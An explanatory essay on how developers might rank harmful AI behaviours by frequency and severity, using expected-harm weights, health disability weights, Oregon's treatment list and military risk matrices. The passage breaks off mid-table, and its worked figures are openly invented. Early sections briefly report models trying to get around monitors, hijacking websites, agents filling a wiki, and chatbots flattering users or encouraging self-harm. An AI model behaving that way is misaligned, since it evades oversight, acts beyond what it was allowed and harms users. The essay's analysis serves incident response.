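# Severity and frequency in ranking harmful AI behaviors for response

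## The ranking problem and a worked example

When an AI system shows several harmful behaviors at once, its developer has to decide which to deal with first. A harmful behavior is a recurring kind of output or action that injures or wrongs someone. A chatbot might flatter its users into bad decisions, give wrong medical advice, and occasionally encourage a suicidal person to end their life. Ranking such behaviors is usually difficult because no single one is both more common and more severe than the rest, which would make it the clear priority. The harms that reach the most people tend to be mild and the severe ones tend to be rare, so ranking by the number of people affected can produce nearly the reverse of ranking by severity.

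The lists can be very long. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, from trying to get around monitors to hijacking websites. The incidents varied in severity, and most caused no known real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked." There are so many incidents partly because the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a misbehavior rate of a few percent yields thousands of cases to look into. Small rates can yield even more cases in public use. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026, according to an OpenAI executive cited in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

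Fixing even one group of behaviors takes many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work on how the chatbot answers users who show signs of psychosis, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment to it. Over several months, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the chatbot's. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 responses. OpenAI estimated that undesired responses became 65 to 80 percent less frequent.

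A developer can also withdraw a model or withhold it from release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Withdrawal stops all of a model's harmful behaviors at once, but also everything useful the model does. No company can withdraw a model for every harmful behavior on a long list, so it still has to decide which ones are bad enough to justify withdrawal.

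### Why outage levels fit harmful outputs badly

Software companies have long sorted outages into numbered severity levels, which determine who gets woken up at night. *Understanding incident severity levels*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, has three: SEV 1 for a service that is down for all customers, SEV 2 for one that is down for some of them, and SEV 3 for a minor inconvenience with a workaround, which can wait for working hours. The British Cabinet Office's *Technical incident management guidance* also sets time limits for its levels. If the network or email fails for all staff, someone must respond within 20 minutes and fix it within an hour. A full outage for a small group of users, or for a single senior member of staff, ranks two levels lower.

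This works well for outages. An hour without email harms most people about equally, so the number of people affected and the length of the outage account for most of the damage. Atlassian also puts lost customer data and breaches of confidentiality at SEV 1, but the levels are based mainly on how much of the service is unavailable and to how many people.

Harmful outputs differ from outages in almost every respect that makes this measure useful. The damage per person ranges from slight overconfidence in a business plan to death. Atlassian says that a fault that crashes an app for 0.05 percent of its users, or one in 2,000, might not be the top priority if other incidents have wider impact. A chatbot that helped to talk one user in ten million into suicide would affect a share of users 5,000 times smaller, and every dashboard would show the service running normally.

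Nor do the people affected necessarily complain. Users notice when a service is down. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In 1.5 million conversations they found severe potential of this kind in fewer than one in a thousand. They then looked at conversations on which users had left feedback, and those with moderate or severe potential had *more* thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A team that waited for complaints would have had the signal backwards. (The study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to do.)

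Some schemes written for AI still rate failures by their effect on operations. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four severity levels from an American military safety standard for AI agents. The top level, "catastrophic," is a failure that compromises the integrity of the overall process. The lowest is a failure with minimal operational impact, which software handles or defers. The scale suits a company whose agents process documents, but it has no obvious place for a well-formed answer that sends a reader to hospital, because the process ran as designed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues more generally that existing models of incident response do not suit the risks of frontier AI and that current practice is fragmented and sometimes improvised.

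### Frequency, severity and risk

Frequency is how many times a behavior causes harm in a stated period, such as a week. It differs from how many times the model produces the output, since many wrong answers hurt nobody. Multiplying the rate of harm per conversation by the number of conversations in that period gives the frequency.

Severity is how bad one instance of the harm is for the person who suffers it. Some definitions are broader. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, lets severity cover harm to an individual, a group, an organization, society or the environment, and Atlassian's definition includes the number of customers affected. The narrower definition avoids counting the people affected twice, once in severity and again in frequency, when the two are combined.

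Medicine has a scale of the narrower kind. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians graded erroneous next steps in patient care by the harm they could do, using the World Health Organization's five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. "Mild" means symptoms with minimal or short-term loss of function that need little or no treatment. "Death" means that, on the balance of probabilities, the incident caused the death or brought it forward in the short term.

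Such classes form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order, like finishing positions in a race. Severe is worse than mild, but the scale doesn't show whether it is three times as bad or three thousand. A ratio scale, such as finishing times, has a true zero, so a 4 is twice as much as a 2. When people number the ordinal classes from 1 to 5 and then do arithmetic with the numbers, the ranking can depend on which numbers they chose. Suppose one behavior causes 30 harms a week at level 2, and another causes 10 harms a week at level 4. Multiplying gives 60 against 40, so the first looks worse. If we relabel the five levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order and the harms themselves stay the same, but the products become 300 and 10,000, and the second looks far worse.

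Real data on AI incidents have this limitation. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from an MIT tracker that rates each one on ten types of harm, with positive levels from 1 to 5. The paper notes that the labels do not justify treating the steps between levels as equal, and it uses counts of incidents at each level instead of averaging the labels.

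To multiply legitimately, someone has to supply severity weights: numbers that say how many mild harms count as much as one graver harm. With weights in hand, the expected harm of a behavior is its frequency multiplied by its average severity. If its harms come in several grades, that equals the sum over the grades:

expected harm = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

where f is the weekly frequency of each grade and w its weight. A behavior that causes 200 harms of weight 1 and 3 harms of weight 50 every week has an expected harm of 200 + 150 = 350.

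Expected harm is one way to measure risk, but standard definitions of risk allow others. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance for drafters of international standards. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm." The EU rail agency's glossary entry, ERA's *Risk*, has nearly the same wording, with frequency in place of probability. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, calls risk "a function of" the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. A combination or function can be any rule that takes two inputs and gives a result, such as multiplying them, looking up a cell in a table, or considering severity first and using probability only to break ties.

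OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades the harmfulness of a model's responses on four levels without multiplying severity by likelihood. Roughly, a response is "negligible" if the worst-case severity is low *or* the likelihood of harm is extremely low. It is "high" if the worst-case severity is high, or if a moderate or severe harm is very likely. Taken literally, both descriptions fit a response that could lead to a death but almost certainly won't. The descriptions are approximate, so this overlap may not reflect how the grading works in practice, but people who rank harms disagree about this sort of case.

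Guide 51 also breaks the probability of harm into parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. This is useful for chatbots because a developer can lower the rate of harm by acting on any of these parts. Suppose one conversation in 50 concerns a medical decision, one in 1,000 of those contains a dangerous error, and one in 20 of those errors puts the user in hospital, while the other 19 users ask a pharmacist or ignore the advice. The rate of harm is then one in a million conversations. The Guide's definition of harm is too narrow for AI, however. It covers only injury or damage to health, property or the environment, so a user whom a chatbot has merely deceived may not count as harmed.

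How a team sorts instances into behaviors matters as much as any of these definitions. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) ran sample incidents through proposed rules for when to alert other countries. In one sample, which involved psychological harms from conversations with AI, each interaction fell below the threshold on its own, and the case triggered escalation only after the rules grouped the interactions into a cluster. Conversely, a team that splits flattery into flattery about health, money and relationships will list three less frequent behaviors instead of one very frequent one.

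### Worst, first to fix, and reportable

"Which behavior comes first?" can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about ranking are sometimes answering different questions.

A ranking of harmful AI behaviors can answer different questions. One is which behavior is worst, which depends only on harm, and the competing views on ranking mainly address this question. Another is which behavior to work on first, which also depends on the cost and speed of a fix. Atlassian draws a similar distinction between severity, which measures impact, and priority, which measures urgency. For example, a typo in a homepage headline has low severity, but a business may want it fixed within minutes.

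A team can sometimes prevent more harm by fixing the less serious problem first, as a hypothetical example shows. Behavior X does 1,000 units of harm a week, and a team of five needs eight weeks to halve it. Behavior Y does 300 units a week, and the same team can eliminate it in one week. If the team starts with X, Y continues for eight extra weeks and does 2,400 units of avoidable harm. If it starts with Y, the improvement to X arrives one week late, which adds 500 units. The team should therefore start with Y, even though X is the more serious problem. It still needs the harm figures to compare the two delays.

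A developer's legal duty to report an incident is separate from the incident's severity. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff determine severity at triage, and the company analyzes in a different step whether any law requires it to notify an authority. An alarming incident may not fit any legal category. After OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and for serious harm, and that the incident did not fit cleanly into either category.

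Voluntary disclosure can also be ordered by how much investigation a case still needs. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, covers cases in which models behave in ways their developer did not intend. According to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, OpenAI publishes a case within six business days if it is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve third parties, take longer, so a serious case can be published after a trivial one.

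### Three behaviors in an invented chat service

The rival ways of ranking are easier to compare on the same set of numbers. This example uses a hypothetical chat service, much smaller than ChatGPT, that has 100 million conversations a week. Its developer knows of three harmful behaviors. Every figure in the table is made up.

| Behavior | Harm | Rate per conversation | Harms per week | Severity weight |
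|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misleading flattery | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| B | Wrong medical advice that leads to a hospital visit | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1,000 |
| C | Encouraging self-harm in a person in crisis, which contributes to a death | 1 in 20 million | 5 | 100,000 |

The behaviors are realistic enough. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it flattered users too much, and families have sued chatbot companies over suicides.

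The weights in the last column are value judgments, while the rates and counts in the two columns before it are facts about the service that better measurement could correct. Under these weights, one death counts as much as 100 hospital visits or 100,000 cases of misleading flattery. No amount of usage data could show that 100,000 is right and 10,000 or 10 million is wrong, and some people would refuse to name a figure at all. The weights are also averages. Most people affected by behavior A lose very little, and a few may lose a great deal.

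The factual columns are also uncertain, especially for C. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This measures how many people in danger were talking to the chatbot, not how often the chatbot made things worse. OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in method change the numbers considerably. The clinicians it consulted agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was desirable.

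Detection is a further problem. Suppose the invented service has an automated filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000. Each week it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and the developer will have to find the five cases of C among them. The same error rate would hardly matter for A, which has a million real cases. Chance also affects the small count much more. If C's true frequency is five a week and the cases are independent, the weekly count will be from two to nine in about 93% of weeks, so it could double or halve without any change in the model. A's count would typically vary by about 0.1%.

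## The case for ranking by expected harm

To rank by expected harm, a developer adds up the harm that each behavior does in a week and responds first to the one with the largest total. The moral premise is that every harm counts, and that equal harms count equally, whoever suffers them. A ranking based only on the worst cases would give no weight to the losses of a million people who each lose a little.

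The total is the sum of frequency times severity weight over every level of harm. For the invented chat service, with its 100 million conversations a week, it comes out like this:

| Behavior | Harms per week × weight | Expected harm per week | Expected harm per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (misleading flattery) | 1,000,000 × 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| C (encouraging self-harm) | 5 × 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.005 |
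| B (wrong medical advice) | 100 × 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

The sum over levels matters most for A, whose weight of 1 is an average. Suppose 999,900 of the flattered users lose half a unit each. The other 100 quit a job or stop taking a medicine because the chatbot encouraged them, and they lose 5,000 units each. Each group then loses about 500,000 units in total. Stopping only those 100 cases would halve A's expected harm, even though 99.99 percent of the flattery would continue.

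The order depends heavily on the weight given to a death. If that weight is w, C's expected harm is 5w, compared with 1,000,000 for A and 100,000 for B. C therefore ranks last when w is below 20,000, second when w is between 20,000 and 200,000, and first when w is above 200,000. Two developers could agree on every fact about the service and still start with different behaviors, because one thinks a death is as bad as 150,000 cases of misleading flattery and the other thinks it is as bad as 250,000.

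This looks like a serious weakness, since the deciding number is a value judgment. Defenders of the method can reply that every other way of choosing also depends on such a number but leaves it unwritten. If A and C would take equal effort to fix, a team deciding which to fix first is implicitly judging whether a death outweighs 200,000 cases of flattery. Writing the number down at least lets colleagues argue about it. But this reply doesn't cover a team that starts with C because it thinks no amount of flattery could ever outweigh a death, since that team has no number to write down.

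### Why fix the exchange rate in advance

Keeping severity weights the same across teams and from week to week avoids wasted effort. Suppose two teams at one company each have time for a single fix. The consumer team can prevent either one death a week or 300,000 cases of misleading flattery, and it chooses to prevent the flattery. The business team can prevent either one death a week or 400,000 cases of flattery, and it chooses to prevent the death because its members have just read about a lawsuit. Together, the teams prevent one death and 300,000 cases of flattery a week. If each had made the opposite choice, they would have prevented one death and 400,000 cases.

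So the company lets 100,000 people a week be misled and gets nothing in return, which is a waste whatever one thinks a life is worth. The teams would avoid this waste if they both gave a life the same weight, whatever that weight was. If it was below 300,000, both teams would work on flattery, and if it was above 400,000, both would work on the deaths. In between, they would make the better pair of choices.

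Publicity is an obvious reason two teams' rankings might diverge like this. The death of a named teenager can fill the news for a week in a way that a million slightly worse business decisions never will. Under a fixed weight, a news story should change the ranking only if it changes someone's estimate of how often a harm happens or how bad it is. Sometimes it will, because a lawsuit can reveal cases missing from the company's logs.

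The ranking also makes sense for a user who is about to start one conversation with the service and doesn't know whether it will be about a business plan, a rash or despair. According to the table, that person faces an expected harm of 0.016 units, of which 0.01 comes from flattery. If they accept the weights and only want to minimize their expected loss, they will want the developer to fix A first. Real users know more about themselves, however, and a person in crisis has good reason to care about C and little reason to care about A.

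If a fixed weight is wrong, the developer repeats the mistake every week and for every behavior, and the mistake is easy to overlook because the totals look exact.

### Norcross on headaches and deaths

The philosopher Alastair Norcross thinks it is hard to accept that harms add up while denying that any number of mild ones could outweigh a death, as many people do. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he addressed consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and argued against the claim that one premature death is worse than any number of fairly minor headaches.

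He argues that if everything worse than a headache were worse than *any number* of headaches, then one mildly sprained ankle would be worse than billions of headaches, which hardly anyone believes. So enough headaches can outweigh a sprain. Enough sprains can likewise outweigh a broken ankle, and the comparisons continue up to some terrible injury, perhaps a mutilation, that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. Some larger number of lesser injuries would be worse than those mutilations, and so on down the chain, so some finite number of headaches is worse than a death.

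One way out is to break a link in the chain by saying that some harm is worse than any number of slightly milder harms. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross points out that it would then be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated. Some philosophers do accept a break somewhere in the chain. For example, Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, defends the view that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life.

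The other way out is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Someone could hold that a million broken legs are worse than one death, and that ten billion mild headaches are worse than a million broken legs, but that one death is still worse than ten billion mild headaches. Norcross imagines a trolley driver with this view who has to choose among the three outcomes. Whichever he picks, one of the others would have been better. Whatever its philosophical merits, this view can't produce a ranked list, because if A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, none of them can go first.

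Norcross says that enough instances of any misfortune short of the worst can outweigh some graver one. That alone doesn't guarantee that the chain reaches death, because the increases in severity could keep shrinking and never get that far. He also needs the claim that enough mutilations would be worse than a death. He presents this as plausible but doesn't prove it, though most people would probably grant it.

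A bigger limitation for a developer is that the argument shows only that *some* number of headaches equals one death. Suppose there are five steps from death down to a headache, and at each step 1,000 cases of the milder harm equal one case of the more serious harm. One death would then equal 10¹⁵ headaches, which is more than 100,000 for every person alive. A developer could accept everything Norcross says, give a death a weight of ten million, and put C first by a wide margin.

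Norcross also tried to show that ordinary people already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would very probably save many lives each year. The benefit of driving faster is mostly convenience, yet few people believe that the country is morally obliged to impose the limit. Anyone who decides that it is obliged will then have to consider the same question for a limit of 40, then 30, and then a ban on private cars.

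If faster driving is acceptable and killing someone to cure headaches is not, there should be a morally important difference between them. Norcross considers eight possible differences and rejects them all. Someone who runs a chatbot would also think of several of them.

- *Nobody knows who the victims are.* Norcross replies with a governor who learns that a few people have survived a disaster in New York and drops a hydrogen bomb on the city. The governor would be no worse if he had first rounded up the survivors and taken their names.
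- *Drivers accept the risk and share the benefit.* But cars also kill children, pedestrians and people who only breathe the exhaust.
- *The deaths are not quite certain.* A victim who must play Russian roulette with a thousand-barreled revolver, with 999 barrels loaded, isn't certain to die either, and this makes the headache case no easier to accept.
- *A government that allows fast driving only lets people die.* Here Norcross imagines Fred, who is rushing to catch the one train that will get a headache cure to the next town in time. On the way he passes a drowning baby. If he leaves her, he hasn't killed her, but leaving her seems just as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches.

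Fred's position is the closest of these to a developer's, because C continues during each week spent on A. (The developer's is arguably worse, since its own product is causing the harm.) Fred's case can also be used against Norcross, who offers it to rule out one explanation of why speed limits seem different. A reader who is certain that Fred must save the baby may conclude that the right explanation is still missing. One possibility is that Fred could save one particular child from near-certain death, whereas a speed limit spreads a tiny risk over millions of people. The revolver example doesn't address this difference, since its victim faces almost the whole risk alone.

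A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), addresses spread-out risks directly and argues that most people accept two comparisons. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill about five of them. The second is that it is better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. If both are right, five million headaches are worse than one death, a specific number that the chain from headaches to mutilations does not provide.

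The same method works on the invented service. A weight of 200,000 for a death means that one case of misleading flattery is as bad as a 1-in-200,000 chance of dying. Anyone who would rather be flattered into a slightly worse decision than take that chance should rank C above A. Most people will find that choice easier than deciding how many cases of flattery equal a death. But the method assumes that the risks people would accept for themselves show how to trade one person's death against other people's annoyances, and that is a large part of what Norcross's opponents deny.

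One of those opponents, Erik Carlson, replied in *Aggregating harms* that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that his analogy with accepted practice is dubious.

### Can anyone measure severity weights?

Even if mild harms can outweigh grave ones in principle, the formula needs weights on a ratio scale. Health researchers have worked hard to find such weights. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world loses to each illness and injury. It measures the loss in disability-adjusted life years, each of which is one year of life lost to early death or the equivalent time in poor health. To convert between the two, researchers give each condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (a loss as bad as death). Living for ten years with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as losing two years of life.

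The original weights came from a small group of health professionals. Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, asked the public instead. They surveyed 13,902 adults in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online. In the main questions, respondents read short descriptions of two people with different health problems and said which of the two was healthier. A statistical model then placed two conditions further apart in severity the more respondents agreed on who was healthier.

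Distances between illnesses don't show how any of them compares with death, so one version of the online survey also asked people to compare programs that save lives with programs that prevent disease. The researchers used the answers, which covered 30 conditions, to place all 220 on the scale from 0 to 1. A tension headache scored 0.040, blindness 0.195, migraine 0.433 and acute schizophrenia, the highest, 0.756. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

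These weights imply an answer to Norcross's question. At a weight of 0.040, losing one year of life is as bad as having a tension headache for 25 years. A death that takes 50 years of life is then as bad as 1,250 years of headache, or about 11 million one-hour headaches.

Disability weights would also change the invented example considerably. Suppose each victim of behavior B is ill from poisoning for a week, with a weight of 0.171, and then recovers fully. One death that comes 50 years early would equal about 15,000 such weeks, whereas the example equates a death with only 100 hospital visits. C's expected harm would then be about 760 times B's instead of five times, and no reasonable correction to the numbers would reverse that order.

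The weights don't help with A, because misleading flattery is not a health condition. Salomon and colleagues chose to measure lost health rather than lost welfare, partly because welfare depends more on a person's circumstances. The close comparison in the example is between A and C, so the best available weights settle only the easier one.

The link to death is also the weakest part of the study. The household surveys had no questions about it, and Salomon and colleagues say they can't tell whether people in different countries trade deaths against illness in the same way. The online respondents had chosen to take part, and 93 percent of them had higher education.

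The weights also change between revisions. Blindness had a weight of 0.60 in the World Health Organization's earlier figures, three times the new one, and infertility fell from 0.18 to about 0.01. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues later re-estimated the whole set in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*. Changes this large could reverse the order of A and C, because A leads by only a factor of two.

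#### Surveys of online harm

Surveys about harmful content on social media cover some of the harms that health researchers leave out. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful post, from clickbait to images of child sexual abuse. Each participant saw half of the 66 kinds. For each, they entered any number from zero up for how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They also rated how upsetting the post was on a five-point scale.

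On the five-point scale, Americans rated child abuse images, the worst category, 1.9 times as severe as clickbait, the mildest. When they could name any sum of money instead, the ratio was about 15. In every country, severity measured in money grew roughly exponentially, by between 1.5 and 3.1 percent with each step up the ranking. A scale that stops at "extremely upsetting" can't capture that growth, so it gives the worst harms similar scores.

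Jiang and colleagues suggest that such answers could show how many cases of spam equal one case of something worse, which is what a severity weight expresses. They call this reductive but a promising first step. However, their calculation changes the ratios between answers, and the formula depends on those ratios. To make people with different ideas about money comparable, they subtracted each person's lowest answer from all of that person's answers and then scaled the results to a common maximum. Suppose someone would fine three posts $100, $200 and $1,000, making the worst post five times as bad as the middle one. After the subtraction, the answers are 0, 100 and 900, and the worst post is nine times as bad as the middle one. The adjustment does preserve the order of the answers and the relative size of the gaps between them.

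People who name a fine are probably thinking about what fine is reasonable, and may not mean it as an exchange rate between harms. Probably no respondent believes that 15 clickbait posts are as bad as one image of child abuse. If the weights in the invented example ran only from 1 to 15, C's expected harm would be 75 compared with A's 1,000,000, and hardly any rare behavior could reach the top of a list. Disability weights and fines are both serious attempts to measure severity, yet they can differ by a factor of many thousands.

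People also disagree about how to rank harmful content by severity. Correlations between two countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.89. Countries mostly agreed about the worst and mildest content, but the highest and lowest national rankings for depictions of self-injury were 45 places apart out of 66. Any developer's list will include some items from the middle of the range, where countries disagree more.

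#### What people count as severe

In a related study, *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people about their reasoning as they sorted 20 categories of content from most to least severe. Forty were experts, mostly from content moderation, and 12 were ordinary social media users. How often a kind of content appeared made no difference to how severe people thought it was, and they ranked rare child exploitation far above common spam. This result suits the expected-harm formula well because the participants were already treating frequency and severity as separate.

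Other results fit ranking by expected harm less well. Half of the participants said that a harm was more severe if a single event hurt more people or involved more attackers. A developer who multiplied their severity ratings by the number of people harmed would count some of those people twice. Most participants also ranked direct harm to individual children above coordinated attacks on many adults, which is hard to reconcile with adding up equal harms. The ranking might fit if the children suffer much more than the adults do. Otherwise, these participants give more weight to some harms than to others of the same size.

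People's idea of severity also included some judgments about blame. Thirty-four participants considered whether the person harmed had a choice, and many thought a harm was less severe if they did. One content policy expert ranked encouraging self-harm below harms that people never consent to, reasoning that people who hurt themselves choose to do it. Applied to behavior C, that reasoning would give a death less weight because the victim was suicidal. A developer may well want to reject that reasoning, but a survey average would include it without anyone noticing.

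A range of weights therefore makes more sense than a single figure. In the example, B comes last whenever a death is weighted above 20,000, and the health surveys suggest that the right weight is far higher when a hospital visit counts as 1,000, so B's position is safe. Whether A or C comes first depends on a judgment that no survey has settled and that the developer has to make openly.

### Oregon's list of medical treatments

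Oregon's state government once tried to rank medical treatments by formula. John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician and president of the state senate, wanted Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, to cover many more of the poor. The state would fund this by no longer paying for the treatments at the bottom of a ranked list. The commission that drew up the list looked for earlier attempts anywhere in the world and found none, according to *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007). The commission paired each medical condition with a treatment and ranked the pairs by cost relative to benefit.

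The 1990 draft list became notorious for ranking tooth capping about as high as surgery for appendicitis, which can be fatal if untreated.

A made-up example shows how a sensible-looking formula can do this. A tooth cap costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by a tenth for four years, which equals 0.4 years of full health. An appendectomy costs $5,000 and gives the patient 50 years of full health. Both cost $100 per year of full health, so they tie. The state could cap 125 teeth for the price of one appendectomy, and by this measure the benefits would be equal.

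The tie comes from dividing benefit by cost. By benefit alone, one appendectomy is worth 125 tooth caps. Oregon was ranking what to pay for first, not which condition is worst, and a developer who ranks behaviors by expected harm doesn't divide by anything. Order also matters more for a software team with a queue, because people keep getting hurt while their problem waits. In Oregon, the order of two treatments had no effect on patients if the state paid for both.

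Still, this doesn't explain the whole reaction. The formula treated 125 capped teeth as equal to one saved life, and many people reject that whatever the costs. The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that the underlying problem was that ranking by cost-effectiveness leaves out the rule of rescue, the strong duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. If he was right, better data would not have saved the list. Opponents of the rule answer that an unidentified patient's life is worth just as much as an identified patient's.

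Another physician, David Eddy, put much of the blame on how Oregon had carried out the method. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to a medical journal, summarizes his argument that the cost data contained errors and the descriptions of patients' quality of life were imprecise. In the made-up example, halving the benefit of a tooth cap from a tenth to a twentieth would double its cost per year of health to $200 and move it well below the appendectomy. Mild conditions are especially sensitive to such errors, because a small absolute mistake is a large share of a small benefit. Flattery in the chat service is sensitive for the same reason. If its true weight is 0.4 instead of 1, A drops below C.

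Eddy's list of faults also included values that the calculation had left out, such as the rule of rescue. This brings him closer to Hadorn than the talk of bad data suggests. Both thought the ranking ignored something people care about, but they disagreed about whether a better calculation could include it.

Oregon replaced the draft with a list organized by category. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery went first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Those that do little or nothing for quality of life went last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments using data on outcomes and its own judgment of whether the order was reasonable. In the summer of 1991, the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 of 709 treatments (Los Angeles Times, 1991), which left out surgery for a slipped disk, number 588.

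The formula ended up with much less power than its designers intended. The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb* cites research finding that Oregon excluded very few services, covered more than it had before, and saved only about 2 percent. Officials moved some treatments across the coverage line by hand to settle controversies. Oregon later brought back numerical weights in another form. A method the state published gives the management of chronic disease a weight of 75, contraception and other reproductive services 70, and the treatment of fatal conditions such as appendicitis 40. These weights apply to whole categories of care, and they reflect a policy of keeping people well as much as any measurement of how bad each illness is.

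Moving items by hand was reasonable where the data were wrong or the formula had left something out. But it weakens a formula that was adopted to resist pressure. If officials can move a treatment whenever its place causes an outcry, the treatments with the loudest supporters will rise, which a fixed exchange rate was supposed to prevent. An AI developer would be tempted to do the same the first time flattery outranked a suicide. It could reduce this risk by agreeing on the weights before anyone calculates the totals, and by applying any later change of weight to every behavior on the list, including those nobody has complained about.

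## The case for severity bands and risk matrices

Ranking behaviors by expected harm requires a rate and a severity weight for each one. Safety engineers often have neither, so they sort hazards into bands of likelihood, such as "remote" or "frequent," and bands of severity, such as "marginal" or "catastrophic." They then look up the priority in a risk matrix, a table that lists a priority for each combination of bands.

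Bands are usable even when data are poor. Even a paper critical of risk matrices, *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), notes that people often recommend them when little or no data exist. In the invented chat service, chance alone can move the weekly count for behavior C, encouraging self-harm, between two and nine. A band of one to ten covers that whole range, so C's priority would stay the same from week to week.

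Looking up a cell is also fast. The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says one advantage of a matrix is that it quickly shows which issues matter most. It suggests using a matrix for new concerns that incidents reveal once a system is in service, which is roughly an AI developer's situation.

A company can also agree on the table before an incident, when nobody knows whose product will land in the top cell. Agreeing early provides some of the same protection against pressure as a fixed severity weight, without requiring anyone to say how many hospital visits equal a death.

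### How MIL-STD-882E works

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programs should assess hazards in equipment, infrastructure and software. According to risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), an earlier edition helped spread risk matrices to many other organizations. The current version is an amendment, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

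An engineer first puts the hazard into one of four severity categories, according to what a mishap could do:

- *Catastrophic:* a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million.
- *Critical:* a permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- *Marginal:* an injury or illness that costs at least one day of work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
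- *Negligible:* a lesser injury or illness, or a loss below $100,000.

Each category also has a criterion for environmental damage.

The engineer then chooses a probability level. The standard prefers real rates where they exist and otherwise accepts verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for "remote." An appendix gives example figures, which appear in the left-hand column here. The two choices together lead to a risk level:

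| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in 1 million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1 million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

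A hazard that could kill someone is always rated at least Medium, however unlikely the death, unless the program eliminates the hazard. Warnings and training don't count as elimination, and the standard advises against relying on them alone for the two worst severity categories. Under that advice, a line under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would not be enough for behavior C.

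The risk level determines who may accept the hazard. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) lets a program manager accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk requires acceptance at the level of a program executive officer, and a High risk requires acceptance by the top acquisition executive of the service or the department. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the equipment's users must also formally agree.

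### Where the three behaviors land

C is Catastrophic because it contributes to a death. B, the wrong medical advice, is only Marginal if each case sends one person to hospital for a while, since Critical requires three people in hospital or a permanent disability. A, the misleading flattery, isn't an injury, so it fits most closely as a financial loss below $100,000, which is Negligible.

The probability level depends on the denominator the developer chooses. The standard suggests the life of one item, flight hours, miles driven or years of service, among others. A chat service could use a single conversation, a year of one user's activity, or a week of activity across the whole service, and the results would be quite different. The middle column of risk levels assumes a user who has 1,000 conversations a year.

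| Behavior | Severity | Per conversation | Per user per year | Whole service per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
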